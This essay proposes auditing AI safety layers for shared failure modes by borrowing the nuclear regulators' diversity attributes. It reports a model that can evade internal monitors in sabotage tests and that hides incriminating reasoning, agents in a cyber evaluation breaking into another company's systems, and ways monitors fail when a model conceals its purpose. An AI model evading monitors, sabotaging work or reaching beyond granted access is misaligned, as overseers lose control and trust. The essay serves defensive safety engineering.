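# Auditing AI safety layers for independence with nuclear diversity attributes

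## Safety layers, shared causes of failure and the nuclear idea of diversity

A safety layer is a measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests or a second model that screens its answers. Companies that build the most capable systems put several layers around each one and count on later layers to catch what earlier ones miss. How well this works depends on how often the layers fail on the same attempt, and examining each layer separately can't show that. Nuclear engineers have worked on the same problem in reactor protection systems since at least the 1970s. They compare two protective systems by how they differ (who built them, what technology they use, what signals they read) and treat enough difference as grounds for expecting them to fail separately. An independence audit of AI safety layers would borrow this method. Nobody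 seems to have published such an audit, so every step from reactors to AI is an extrapolation.

The strategy behind all this is defense in depth, the use of several protective measures so that safety holds when one of them fails. The classic example is a nuclear reactor. In *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Preckshot (1994) names the cladding around the fuel, the pressure vessel and the containment as three physical barriers that radiation must breach before reaching anyone.

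AI developers have adopted the phrase "defense in depth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an OpenAI post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, that lists it as a core principle. In August 2026 OpenAI used the phrase to describe the security controls on its research environment. A month later it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that it calls Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's safety testing, describes refusal as "only one layer of our safety stack".

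A single safety layer is not enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around refusal training. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Even after this large improvement, other layers would need to stop about one attack in twelve.

### The layers around a frontier model

OpenAI's documents on Astra describe measures of seven kinds.

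| Layer | What it reads | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation, as the model itself processes it | A harmful answer or action, before the model produces it |
| Input and output classifiers | The text of prompts and answers | Disallowed content on its way in or out |
| Activation probes | The model's internal numerical states | A harmful answer while the model is still writing it |
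| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | The model's written reasoning and what it does with its tools | An unauthorized course of action, by pausing or ending the task |
| Permission limits and sandboxes | Who is asking, and what file, network or tool the model tries to reach | Anything outside the granted access |
| Account enforcement | An account's flagged behavior over time | A persistent abuser, by restriction or a ban |
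| Human review | Cases and alerts that automated systems pass on | Misuse or a runaway job that needs a person's judgment |

The seven rows in the table do not amount to seven separate chances of catching an attack, because one layer can depend on another. OpenAI, for example, runs its classifiers, which are models that label inputs or outputs as allowed or harmful, in two tiers. A fast classifier decides only whether a message concerns biological and chemical topics or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model works out which category of threat the response falls into and blocks the high-risk ones. The slower model receives only what the first tier has flagged, so it cannot catch an attack that the first tier misses.

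Activation probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, are small classifiers that read an AI model's internal numerical states instead of its text. When a pattern in these states suggests that the model is about to produce something harmful, the system holds back the text while a separate check examines the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes new probes for each one.

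The monitor of reasoning and actions has a different weakness, which is that much of its evidence comes from the model it watches. It reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces as it works. It runs alongside the task, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information into its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers tell it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Those results come from tests that push the model to evade, but they show that a layer can weaken because the underlying model has changed, even when the layer itself has no defect.

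Permission limits and sandboxes (computing environments that restrict what a program can reach) only have to enforce a boundary, not recognize harm. OpenAI reserves some help with legitimate but risky work for vetted users. It also hardened the isolation and network controls of its training infrastructure after agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

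Account enforcement and human review work more slowly. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. Inside OpenAI, the monitoring system pages staff who can stop a running job. So people mostly get involved late, in cases that an automated system has already flagged.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI is less worried about a single response that gets past one layer, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and refusals, blocks and bans make each step harder. This argument is fair as long as each bypass takes fresh effort. A universal jailbreak, which works on many different forbidden requests without redesign, removes much of that effort. OpenAI thinks some will probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and it aims to make them hard to find.

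### Redundancy, diversity and independence

Redundancy means having more than one unit for a job, so that the job still gets done when one unit breaks. A reactor protection system has several channels, each of which turns a sensor signal into a vote on whether to act, for instance by shutting down the reactor. If one sensor drifts or one circuit board fails, the other channels outvote it. Preckshot considers redundancy an adequate answer to random failures like these, but redundancy does not address failures that are not random.

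Diversity means using different systems for the same or an equivalent job so that one cause does not disable both. The British plant at Sizewell, for example, has a primary protection system built on microprocessors and a secondary one built on analog electronics.

Two safety layers are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Engineers can install redundancy and diversity, but independence describes how the finished systems behave and must be shown by evidence. Preckshot uses the word differently, to mean separation that engineers can install, with separate power supplies, electrical isolation and no shared memory. The guide treats this separation as a precondition, so an assessor must assume that two systems fail together if a fault in one can spread to the other, however different they are.

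The benefit of a second safety layer depends on how independent its misses are of the first layer's. Suppose two layers each miss 1 attempt in 100, and they face a million attempts. The first layer lets 10,000 through. If the second layer's misses are independent of the first's, it stops 99% of those, and 100 attempts succeed, or 1 in 10,000. If the second layer misses exactly the same attempts as the first, all 10,000 succeed, or 1 in 100, and the second layer adds nothing. In both cases, testing each layer separately would show that it stops 99% of attempts.

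The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Independence is the special case in which the last term equals the second layer's ordinary miss rate, so the two layers' miss rates can be multiplied. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this product rule for any number of layers and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A second layer's worth depends on this last, conditional term, and to measure it a tester has to give the second layer the attempts that the first one missed.

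Even a small overlap greatly raises the combined miss rate. Suppose that 1 attempt in 1,000 exploits a weakness common to both layers, and that their other misses are independent. Each layer still misses 1 in 100 attempts overall, but together they miss about 1 in 925, almost eleven times the rate if all their misses were independent. The common weakness accounts for more than nine in ten of the attempts that succeed, so fixing other weaknesses in either layer would barely reduce the total.

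If we assume independence, we can also overestimate how many attempts get past both layers. Two layers that cover each other's blind spots would do better than independent ones, and if they never missed the same attempt, nothing would get through. It is a separate question whether anyone can build such a pair on purpose.

### Latent faults and triggers

Engineers call the overlap a common-cause failure, in which a single event or cause makes two or more systems fail. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), written by a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the fullest account of how this happens in digital reactor systems. It draws on international standards that trace such failures to a latent fault and a trigger. A latent fault is a defect that goes unnoticed in a system until some condition, the trigger, activates it.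 A common-cause failure requires the same latent fault in several systems and a trigger that reaches all of them at about the same time.

Redundant channels that run identical software can all fail at once. For example, four channels might each have their own sensor, power supply and cabinet but run the same program, which mishandles one rare combination of readings. The fault can stay hidden for years because that combination never comes up and every routine test passes. Then an accident produces it. All four sensors are measuring the same reactor, so all four programs receive the combination almost together and make the same mistake. The channels vote unanimously for the wrong result, and the plant is no better protected than it would be with one channel.

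Assessors worried less about common failures in older analog equipment because, as Preckshot explains, they could usually assume that any such failure would come from slow processes such as corrosion or early wear. Software faults don't give the warning that these slow processes do.

Removing either the shared fault or the simultaneous trigger helps prevent channels from failing together. Software that runs for a long time can fill up its memory buffers and fail, and channels that started together may then fail together. Engineers can stagger the restarts so that the fault, though still in every channel, no longer makes them all fail at once. The NRC report lists other triggers, including maintenance errors, electrical surges and dependence on a calendar date, and recommends designs that avoid them. It also notes that nobody can be sure of having thought of every trigger.

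Faults can also come from the specification, the statement of what a system must do. A mistake there passes into every system that engineers build from it, whether the hardware is analog or digital. This happens even when the teams building the systems work separately and use different tools.

US regulators turned to diversity because they could neither prove software free of faults nor list the faults in advance. NRC staff had studied the problem in a Westinghouse protection system in 1979. It became pressing around 1990, when designs for new reactors relied on digital protection and placed identical copies of software in redundant channels. In July 1993 the commission approved a four-point position. Under it, if a postulated common failure could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a diverse means of performing that function or a different one, and document why the same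 failure is unlikely to affect it. Preckshot's 1994 report, NUREG/CR-6303, turned this position into a method of analysis. Plant owners found the method hard to apply because it did not specify which combinations of differences were sufficient. NUREG/CR-7007, published in 2010, addressed how much diversity is enough and sorted the ways two systems can differ into seven diversity attributes.

Citing British research, the Oak Ridge team accepts in its NRC report that nobody can show with mathematical rigor that deliberate differences make systems fail independently, and that nobody could yet quantify the effect. The team based its answer on qualitative evidence and established practice, which it judged good enough to support a benefit.

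OpenAI already reasons in a similar way about AI. It trains Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers and offline measures in order "to decorrelate our safeguards", according to the OpenAI card. But separate training does not guarantee that the layers' failures will be uncorrelated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, warns that defense in depth depends on independence, which redundancy alone does not provide. An audit by attributes would need evidence that differences in attributes predict separate failures, since neither good intentions nor the number of layers establishes this.

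## How nuclear assessors judge diversity from attributes

In Preckshot's 1994 method, the assessor assumes that a common-cause failure has happened, without estimating how likely it is, and checks whether the equipment that still works would contain the radiation. Diversity matters only when the assessor decides which pieces of equipment must be assumed to fail together.

### Blocks and assumed failures

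The assessor first divides the protection system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures the assessor can assume will not spread to other parts. Typical blocks are a computer, a local network or a programmable logic controller (a small industrial computer that runs control programs). The assessor then doesn't have to list software faults one by one, which Preckshot considers impossible in any useful amount of time. Listing them is also unnecessary, because many different faults inside a computer lead to the same wrong output.

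The boundaries between blocks are less obvious. Physical and electrical separation contains a physical fault, but faults that travel as data are harder to stop. A program may crash on a message it wasn't written to handle, or hang while waiting for one that never arrives. Two computers in different cabinets may therefore have to count as one block if a network link lets one disrupt the other. Preckshot is also skeptical of claims that two programs on one computer are independent because the operating system keeps them apart, since that separation is only as reliable as the operating system.

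The assessor then classifies the blocks as identical or diverse. Blocks count as identical unless the chance of a common failure affecting them together is acceptably low, and an applicant who calls them diverse has to document why.

Next, the assessor takes one set of identical blocks and assumes that all of them fail at once, in every redundant copy of the protection system. The failed blocks put out the most harmful signals they credibly could, whatever their inputs. All the other blocks work perfectly, so they respond to the false signals as if they were real. The assessor records what happens, then repeats the process for each remaining set on the list. For instance, four channels that run the same program make up one identical set, so the plant has to be protected without any of them.

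Four lines of defense, which Preckshot calls echelons, might still respond: the control system that runs the reactor day to day, the system that shuts it down, the system that starts emergency cooling and similar measures, and the displays and manual controls that operators use. The backup can be ordinary control equipment that isn't safety-grade, if it is good enough, or operators, if they have enough time and information.

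The assessor pairs each assumed failure with each upset and accident in the plant's safety analysis and calculates the consequences under realistic assumptions. For an upset that operators should expect at least once in the plant's life, the radiation dose must not exceed 10% of the regulatory limit and the reactor's cooling circuit must remain intact. For a rare accident, the dose may reach the full limit, but the containment must hold. If the plant misses one of these targets, the applicant can correct the weakness or document a reason for not correcting it.

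Assessors look especially closely at shared sensors, because one faulty sensor can both cause an accident and disable the defense against it. If the control and shutdown systems read the same sensor, a false reading can make the control system drive the reactor toward an unsafe state and keep the shutdown system from responding.

The NRC's review guidance has kept this basic approach. Under Branch Technical Position 7-19 (Revision 9, May 2024), reviewers check that an applicant has assessed its digital systems for common-cause failures from latent design defects. They also check that the applicant has dealt with each vulnerability through diverse equipment or another justified approach, which may draw on risk analysis.

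### Seven attributes and their criteria

Preckshot gave assessors six attributes for comparing two blocks, each with a list of criteria ranked from largest to smallest presumed effect. The NRC's 2010 report turned them into seven attributes with 25 criteria.

| Attribute | Criteria, from most to least effective |
|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies; different approaches within a technology; different architectures |
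| Equipment manufacturer | Different makers of fundamentally different designs; same maker of fundamentally different designs; different makers of the same design; same maker of different versions of one design |
| Logic processing equipment | Different processing architectures; different versions of one architecture; different ways of integrating components; different data-flow architectures |
| Function | Different underlying mechanisms; different purpose, function, control logic or means of actuation; different response times |
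| Life-cycle | Different design companies; different management teams in one company; different designers, engineers or programmers; different testers, installers or certifiers |
| Signal | Different quantities sensed through different physical effects; different quantities sensed through the same effect; the same quantity read by a separate set of similar sensors |
| Logic | Different algorithms and program structure; different timing or sequence of steps; different operating systems or other software that the program runs on; different programming languages or other ways of expressing the functions |

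These examples illustrate the less obvious rows. Inserting control rods and adding boron to the water both slow the nuclear reaction, but through different mechanisms, which is the strongest level of functional difference. Neutron flux and pressure are different quantities that sensors detect through different physical effects. Water level and flow are also different quantities, but if differential pressure sensors measure both, a problem with that kind of sensor could affect both readings.

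The team changed the list because the 1994 version was written on the assumption that the next generation of protection systems would run on computers. Some designers instead proposed chips with the logic built into their circuits, so the team split equipment diversity into manufacturer and processing equipment, and renamed software diversity "logic". It also renamed human diversity "life-cycle", which seems to suit the criteria better because they cover the companies, managers, designers and testers involved at successive stages of a system's life.

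Preckshot considered the human attribute the hardest to weigh. He ranked management above individual engineers because managers control engineers' resources and work culture. But a different organization with little nuclear experience may add a lot of diversity and also make basic errors that an experienced one would avoid.

He also warned that apparent differences can be false. Many computer designs from different suppliers use the same chips. In the most extreme cases, two suppliers buy the same printed circuit board from one manufacturer and sell it under their own labels. An assessor who only checks the suppliers' names would record a difference that doesn't exist. Two types of computer can also run the same software, because programmers can often move a program from one to the other.

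Separate programming teams may not help as much as their managers hope. Preckshot cites sparse evidence, from an experiment by Knight and Leveson, that programmers working from the same requirements make similar mistakes too often.

Some differences lose their value when the technology changes. Designers of older relay systems sometimes paired a device that acts when it loses power with one that acts when it gains power, though this was less effective than engineers had supposed. In a digital system, a programmer can create the same difference by adding one instruction that flips a yes to a no, which hardly protects against anything.

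The attributes also overlap. Two computers with different processor architectures need different compilers and other support software, so choosing different hardware also changes the software. Preckshot says he separated the attributes for convenience and that they are not independent of each other.

He gives no formula for combining the attributes. A non-digital system easily counts as diverse from a digital one. Two digital systems on different equipment from different makers count as diverse if they also differ somewhat in function and signal, or in software. If one developer builds both on similar equipment, they probably need different software plus a difference in function or signal. In every case the applicant has to write down the argument for diversity. With so little guidance, plant owners tended to conclude that human diversity was the only attribute they could use without much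 regulatory uncertainty.

### Strategies A, B and C

The 2010 report offers owners three families of ready-made combinations, sorted by how far apart the technologies are.

Strategy A uses fundamentally different technologies, such as an analog system to back up a digital one. Strategy B uses distinct approaches within one technology. Its main example is the Finnish plant Olkiluoto-3, which combines general-purpose microprocessors with field-programmable gate arrays. A microprocessor executes instructions one after another, whereas a gate array passes signals through configured circuits and has no instructions to fetch. Strategy C varies the technology least, using different architectures of the same kind of device, such as Pentium and PowerPC microprocessors.

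The team sorted the strategies by technology because technology is easy to observe and a change in it also changes many of the other attributes. For example, an analog system probably comes from a different company than the digital one, and its engineers will have written no software for it. The report calls these side effects inherent diversity, as opposed to differences that designers introduce intentionally.

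When the technologies are more similar, designers have to add more differences deliberately. The baseline for Strategy B requires deliberately different manufacturers, processing equipment and life-cycle teams. The baseline for Strategy C also requires deliberately different logic. Both baselines assume that the plant already has the differences in function and signal that nuclear engineers traditionally use.

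An applicant who follows a baseline or one of its accepted variants only has to show that the design matches it. An applicant who proposes another combination has to show that it would work as well against the failures in question and give a convincing rationale. The team drew the baselines from what it found in use at nuclear plants abroad and in a few other industries, and from its own judgment of what each difference should achieve. It also produced a scoring tool for comparing unusual designs with the baselines.

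### How the score works

The tool is a spreadsheet that credits a design for each of the 25 criteria it meets. Two kinds of weight determine how much each credit is worth.

The weight of a criterion depends only on its place in the 1994 ranking:

criterion weight = (number of criteria in the attribute − rank + 1) ÷ (sum of all the ranks).

An attribute with three criteria therefore has weights of 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. One with four has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

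The weight of an attribute depends on how often other engineers have used it. The team collected diversity strategies from nuclear plants, other industries and published regulatory or research positions, and used 15 of them:

attribute weight = (recorded uses of its criteria) ÷ (15 × number of criteria that one design can use together).

The 15 strategies used the life-cycle attribute's four criteria 7, 5, 15 and 14 times. That is 41 of a possible 60 uses, so the attribute's weight is 0.683. All 15 strategies used some form of design diversity, so the design attribute has a weight of 1.

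For each attribute, the spreadsheet adds up the weights of the criteria the design meets and multiplies the sum by the attribute's weight. It then adds the seven results, multiplies by 100 and divides by 271, the average score of the 15 strategies. A design passes if it scores at least 1.0.

The appendix gives an example in which a plant's owner finds that a software failure in the reactor protection system, combined with a large pipe break, might exceed safety limits. The existing system already uses different mechanisms and functions and reads different quantities, and the tool adds an inherent credit for different algorithms. The total is 152, or 0.56 after the division, which is well below the threshold. The owner then designs an analog backup with components from a different company.

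For comparison, the team scored a similar real proposal, in which a US plant with a digital protection system proposed a backup based on a different technology. It scored 336, or 1.24. The table below breaks down both totals by attribute, using the published weights.

| Attribute | Attribute weight | Points, existing protection system | Points, proposed backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.000 | 0 | 66.7 |
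| Equipment manufacturer | 0.250 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Logic processing equipment | 0.644 | 0 | 45.1 |
| Function | 0.600 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Life-cycle | 0.683 | 0 | 47.8 |
| Signal | 0.867 | 72.2 | 43.3 |
| Logic | 0.733 | 29.3 | 73.3 |
| **Total** | | **152** | **336** |
| **Total ÷ 271** | | **0.56** | **1.24** |

Most of the backup's points come from inherent credits. When a designer marks "different technologies", the spreadsheet also gives credit for a different architecture, manufacturer, processing equipment, design company, engineers and testers. With the published weights, these credits and the mark itself come to about 170 points. The mark also seems to add three of the backup's four logic credits, because the existing system has the same marks for function and gets only the credit for different algorithms. That one mark is therefore worth at least 210 points, more than three-quarters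 of the passing score. The team tells designers to remove any credit that doesn't hold, for instance when one manufacturer makes both systems. The score therefore depends on somebody checking these credits, and the relabeled circuit boards show how easily a check of manufacturers can go wrong.

### How good the score is as evidence

Michael Waterman of the NRC, the tool's main author, and Richard Wood of Oak Ridge presented a draft to a panel of outside experts a year before publication. The transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (2009) shows that the panel found the idea useful but had serious doubts about the numbers.

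Dennis Bley, a member of the committee, objected that the data only show what people have tried, not how well it worked. Waterman replied that diverse backups exist for unusual accidents, so they rarely have to act and there is little performance to measure. He added that owners would have replaced the systems if they hadn't been effective. The first reply weakens the second, because owners whose backups almost never have to act have few chances to find out that one doesn't work. An approach's popularity is some evidence of what experienced engineers believe, but it can't show that they are right.

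Cost makes popularity a less reliable guide even to what designers believe. Another member, John Stetkar, pointed out that designers had chosen different architectures more than twice as often as different technologies, although the 1994 ranking puts architectures last. If use indicates effectiveness, the ranking is wrong. Waterman answered that designers often can't afford the better option. That is surely true, but it makes frequency of use a poor measure of effectiveness, and the attribute weights depend on it entirely. In the published counts, different architectures are still used more often than different technologies, nine times compared with three.

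The criterion weights are written as decimals, which makes them look better supported than they are. Preckshot had ranked the criteria without saying how much better one was than the next. Waterman told the panel that he had no data on the size of the gaps and had picked evenly spaced weights because they were simple. The 2010 report defends the ranking on the grounds that the NRC and the industry had accepted it since 1994 and nobody had revised it. But nothing tested the ranking in those years, so they could just as easily have accepted a wrong one.

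An attribute's weight also depends on how its criteria are counted. Waterman told the panel that the four manufacturer criteria were mutually exclusive, so a design could use only one of them. The published appendix divides as if a design could use all four, which gives the manufacturer attribute a weight of 0.25. Under the rule Waterman described, the published counts would give it a weight of 1, the same as design diversity, with no change in the equipment.

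Stetkar's main concern was that the weights are fixed in advance, whatever failure a plant is trying to prevent. He compared them to his own driving habits. If he always turns left out of his driveway to avoid a hazard on the right, that habit is no guide to protecting a nuclear plant. Myron Hecht, a consultant to the panel, gave the example of two versions of a program, written in different programming languages, that read their settings from the same database. The different languages raise the score, but an incorrect setting makes both versions fail. Wood agreed that different software would not help in that case but that other kinds of diversity might.

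The published guidance partly addresses this objection by requiring applicants to identify the common-cause failures first and justify each attribute as a response to them. This is sensible, and an assessor who follows it will probably catch Hecht's database. But the assessor would catch it through the failure analysis, and the score stays the same whether or not anyone has done that analysis properly.

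Hecht also asked why the team hadn't based the weights on recorded defects. One reason was that nobody had compiled those data when the research began. Wood's better reason was that engineers usually fix a design when they see a defect, so diversity is there for the faults nobody has seen yet. Weights based on known defects could prepare a plant for the wrong failures. This is a fair argument for relying on judgment, but it leaves the weights without failure data to support them. If experts share a mistaken belief about what makes systems fail separately, the tool will reproduce it.

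The team compared the tool's results with NRC decisions. Besides the proposed backup, it scored a typical Westinghouse system that takes over when the reactor fails to shut down, and got 291, or 1.07. The NRC had accepted both designs, so high scores were encouraging. Bley wanted to see the tool applied to designs the agency had rejected, or to early versions of a system that engineers later improved. Without such cases, it is hard to tell whether the tool separates good designs from bad ones or gives most designs high scores. He also recalled a method for estimating human error that gave almost the same answer in every case once analysts had added enough weighted factors. Waterman had noticed that correcting mistakes in his data barely changed the scores. This reassured him, but the scores would also barely change if the tool were insensitive to its inputs.

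Waterman told the panel that the weights look quantitative, "but it's subjectivity hidden underneath quantification." Wood called the tool a way of comparing designs and warned against treating its output as an absolute measure of diversity. At that stage Waterman wanted a broad range of acceptable scores to help reviewers see where to look harder, and he said that a low-scoring design could still be approved.

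The published appendix is stricter and sets 1.0 as the threshold for acceptance. Since 1.0 is the average of the 15 strategies, some of the designs and positions that define the standard must fall below it. The appendix gives the average as 271 ± 64, so a strategy at the lower end of that spread would score 0.76. Hecht had warned the panel that people find a number compelling, and a fixed threshold makes it easier to forget how the number was derived.

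## What the attributes would mean for AI safety layers

The nuclear weights are based on how often reactor designers used each kind of difference, so they can't transfer to AI, where nobody has a comparable record. The attributes might still be useful because they give an auditor a list of questions to ask about any two safety layers. The translation that follows is a new proposal, and nobody has tested whether it predicts which AI layers fail together.

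This kind of audit would only point to layers that might fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) draws on research into combined classifiers, where engineers have to verify that two classifiers fail on different inputs, because classifiers that look different may still fail on the same ones. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, adds that a difference in technology earns credit only against a particular failure mechanism. So for each attribute, the auditor should ask what failure the difference would prevent.

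| Attribute | Proposed AI counterpart | Strong difference | Weak difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The kind of mechanism | A language-model judge and a permission limit | Two language-model judges with different instructions |
| Equipment manufacturer | The developer | One company's classifier and another's sandbox | Two versions of one company's classifier |
| Logic processing equipment | Chips, the software that runs models on them, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model processes | A neural network on graphics chips and an ordinary program on a general-purpose processor | Two models on successive generations of one chip |
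| Function | The way the layer prevents harm | Judging content and limiting actions | Judging the prompt and judging the answer |
| Life-cycle | Teams, labelers, red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), test sets and contractors | Separate organizations that build, label and test | One team with two groups of testers |
| Signal | What the layer reads | The model's activations and the account's history | The same prompt, read by two classifiers |
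| Logic | Network architecture and training method | A large language model that learned from human ratings and a simple probe that learned from labeled examples | The same network, rewritten in another programming framework |

### Mechanism, maker and machinery

A language-model judge assesses whether a message or planned action looks harmful. A clever argument can mislead the judge but has no effect on a permission limit, which blocks access to a file whatever reason the user gives. Arguments also have no effect on a fixed rule, such as a ban on commands that delete a database, but an attacker may find a command with the same effect that the rule doesn't match. An activation probe is more like the judge because both learned from examples, although the probe's input is a model's activations instead of text.

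The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators have given similar advice about AI in nuclear facilities. Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) suggests pairing AI with the simplest possible technology, so that unknown failures of the AI don't cause harm. Engineers can analyze how a simple device fails, which they can't yet do for a large neural network.

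As in a reactor, safety layers that use different mechanisms usually differ in other ways too. A permission limit isn't trained, so it can't inherit mistakes from training data. But a developer can lose this advantage without noticing. Suppose a company asks its language model to write the access rules for its agents, then uses the same model to judge what the agents do. If the model doesn't recognize some route to a sensitive file as dangerous, the rules leave it open and the judge lets the agent take it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes the same problem in software, where related models write, defend and test the code, and every stage has the same blind spot.

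*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) measures whether rules and judges fail separately when they approve or block an agent's actions. The closest earlier study covered seven defenses against jailbreaks. Only one was a language-model judge and none was a hand-written rule, so the study couldn't test the largest difference in design.

The nuclear ranking for the manufacturer attribute puts two fundamentally different designs from one maker above the same design from two makers. That order seems right for AI too, because one company's classifier and sandbox probably have less in common than two companies' classifiers that started from the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

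Companies that adapt the same downloaded model and sell it under their own names are like suppliers of relabeled circuit boards. A distilled model, which learned by imitating another model's answers, is harder to spot because it can have its own architecture and parameters, yet it can still reproduce many of the original's mistakes. An auditor therefore needs to know each model's lineage, not just the company name. The lineage is the chain of data, base models and outputs of other models that a developer used to make the model. Tieman and Markou (2026) warn in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that models can differ in provider, architecture, size and training procedure without behaving independently.

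Differences in processing equipment mostly protect against breakdowns. If two classifiers run on the same servers, one crash can disable both, and the harm depends on whether the system blocks messages or lets them through when a classifier doesn't answer. Different equipment probably does little to stop a persuasive prompt, because a model gives nearly the same answers on any chip. The tokenizer is an exception, because an odd spelling or an invisible character can garble the same word for two classifiers that share one. The nuclear score gives this attribute slightly more weight than function, but for misuse of AI it should probably count for much less.

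### What a layer does and what it reads

Judging content and limiting actions are the closest AI equivalent of control rods and boron, since they prevent harm by different means. Checking both the prompt and the answer is a much weaker combination, because both checks depend on recognizing dangerous content, and an attacker who disguises the request and asks for a disguised answer may get past both. Account enforcement meets the lowest-ranked nuclear criterion for functional diversity, a different response time, because it acts after an account has built up a record.

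Functional diversity is easier to build against misbehaving agents than against requests for dangerous information, so developers can't always get the strong version. An agent that tries to break into a server has to take an action, which a permission limit can block. When a user asks how to make a toxin, the developer wants to prevent the answer itself, and no later action happens inside the developer's system. In that case, the only limit that doesn't depend on judging the content is a limit on who may use the model.

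For the signal attribute, a layer might read the prompt, the answer, the model's written reasoning, its activations, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) or the account's history. Account history and activations are about as different as two signals can be. The prompt and the answer are different quantities, but both are text, much as water level and flow are different quantities that engineers often measure with the same kind of sensor.

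Counting signals can mislead an auditor, because the answer, the written reasoning and the tool calls all come from the monitored model. A model that concealed its purpose might conceal it in all three. A monitor that relies on the model's description of its work has a weakness like that of the shared sensors Preckshot warned about. An operating system log of the files the agent opened and the connections it made is a better second signal, as long as the agent can't edit the log.

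### Who builds a layer, and how it learns

Two companies can build their layers separately and still send their training examples to the same contractor for labeling. If the contractor's instructions classify a type of dangerous request as harmless, both layers learn the mistake. A firm that red-teams both layers will probably try the same attacks on each. Two teams that adjust their layers against the same public test set will tend to fix the same failures and overlook the same others. The life-cycle comparison should therefore cover the people and test materials at every stage, as well as the companies.

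The nuclear criteria for this attribute also cover the technicians who maintain the equipment. For AI, that would mean the staff who set alarm thresholds and approve exceptions after launch. If one employee relaxes the thresholds of two classifiers after complaints about false alarms, they can weaken both on the same day.

Logic is the attribute that changes most when applied to AI. Programmers write the logic of reactor software, so an assessor can compare two programs. A neural network acquires most of its logic in training, and nobody can read that logic from the parameters in the same way. The auditor has to compare the developers' choices, mainly the architecture and the training method. For agents, Tieman and Markou suggest comparing the whole configuration, including instructions, memory, tools and surrounding software. Under that approach, two judges that use the same model with different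 instructions would get a little credit for logic diversity.

Two networks with different architectures can learn much the same thing from the same training examples, but none of the seven attributes covers training data.

### Training data as an eighth attribute

The 2010 NRC report traces common faults to sources including requirements, components, manufacturing lines, people and tools. Training data belongs to more than one of these groups, so it fits none of the attributes well.

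Training data works partly as a specification. Examples that people have marked as harmful define harm for a classifier, which may never learn to detect a kind of harm that the examples leave out. Training data is also a raw material, because a language model gets its knowledge from text. Poisoned documents, planted to change how models behave, therefore resemble a bad batch of components that several manufacturers have bought. Training data can also act as a tool. Developers often use one model to write or label examples for another, and the first model's errors then enter the second, much as a compiler's errors enter every program it processes.

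If an auditor divided data among the existing attributes, with the labelers under life-cycle and the supplier under manufacturer, two layers could earn credit on most of the seven attributes and still have learned from the same examples. Suppose one company builds a language-model judge and another builds an activation probe, with different chips, teams and training methods. If both took their attack examples from the same public collection, an attack unlike anything in that collection could get past both.

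For these reasons the proposal adds training data as a separate attribute. The 2010 report set a precedent by splitting equipment diversity into two attributes. The proposed criteria below are listed from most to least effective, as in the nuclear format. They distinguish the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns, from the safety examples that later teach it what to refuse or flag.

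| Rank | Proposed criterion for training data |
|---|---|
| 1 | Separate corpora and safety examples from different kinds of source, with no other model's output in both |
| 2 | Separately collected corpora and safety examples whose sources overlap |
| 3 | Either the pretraining corpus or the safety examples in common, but not both |
| 4 | The same corpora and examples, with different selections or different labelers |
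| 5 | The same data with a different random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values and the order of its examples |

The ranking depends on how many of the three roles a difference affects. Two layers at the top of the ranking share no specification, raw material or tool through their data. A new random seed changes none of these. It may change which borderline cases a network gets wrong, but the network still can't learn about an attack that the data leaves out.

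The ranking is least certain in the middle of the list. A shared pretraining corpus might matter more for a judge that relies on broad knowledge, and shared safety examples might matter more for a small classifier. Neither is known to matter more in general, so the proposal ranks them equally. The criteria should also be ranked without numerical weights. With five criteria, the NRC's formula would give a new seed one-fifth as much credit as entirely separate data, and no evidence supports that fraction.

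Two large language models may never reach the top rank, because their developers collect much of the same data from the public web. Developers also tend to keep the details confidential. An AI auditor could follow the nuclear rule for blocks and record the data as common until the developer produces evidence that it isn't.

Comparing models' outputs offers an indirect check on their independence. Tieman and Markou estimate how different two models' underlying processes are from their answers to open-ended prompts, and their measure modestly predicted which pairs among 38 models made the same errors on other tasks. An unusually close match could prompt an auditor to ask about lineage, but it wouldn't reveal the cause, because training data, later training and even the settings for generating answers can all make outputs alike.

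### A common list of harms

A developer's written behavior policy or list of harms is better treated as a requirement than as a property of any one layer. Refusal training, classifiers and human reviewers may all rely on the same document to define what they should stop. If the document omits a dangerous use, all three can work as intended and still let that use through.

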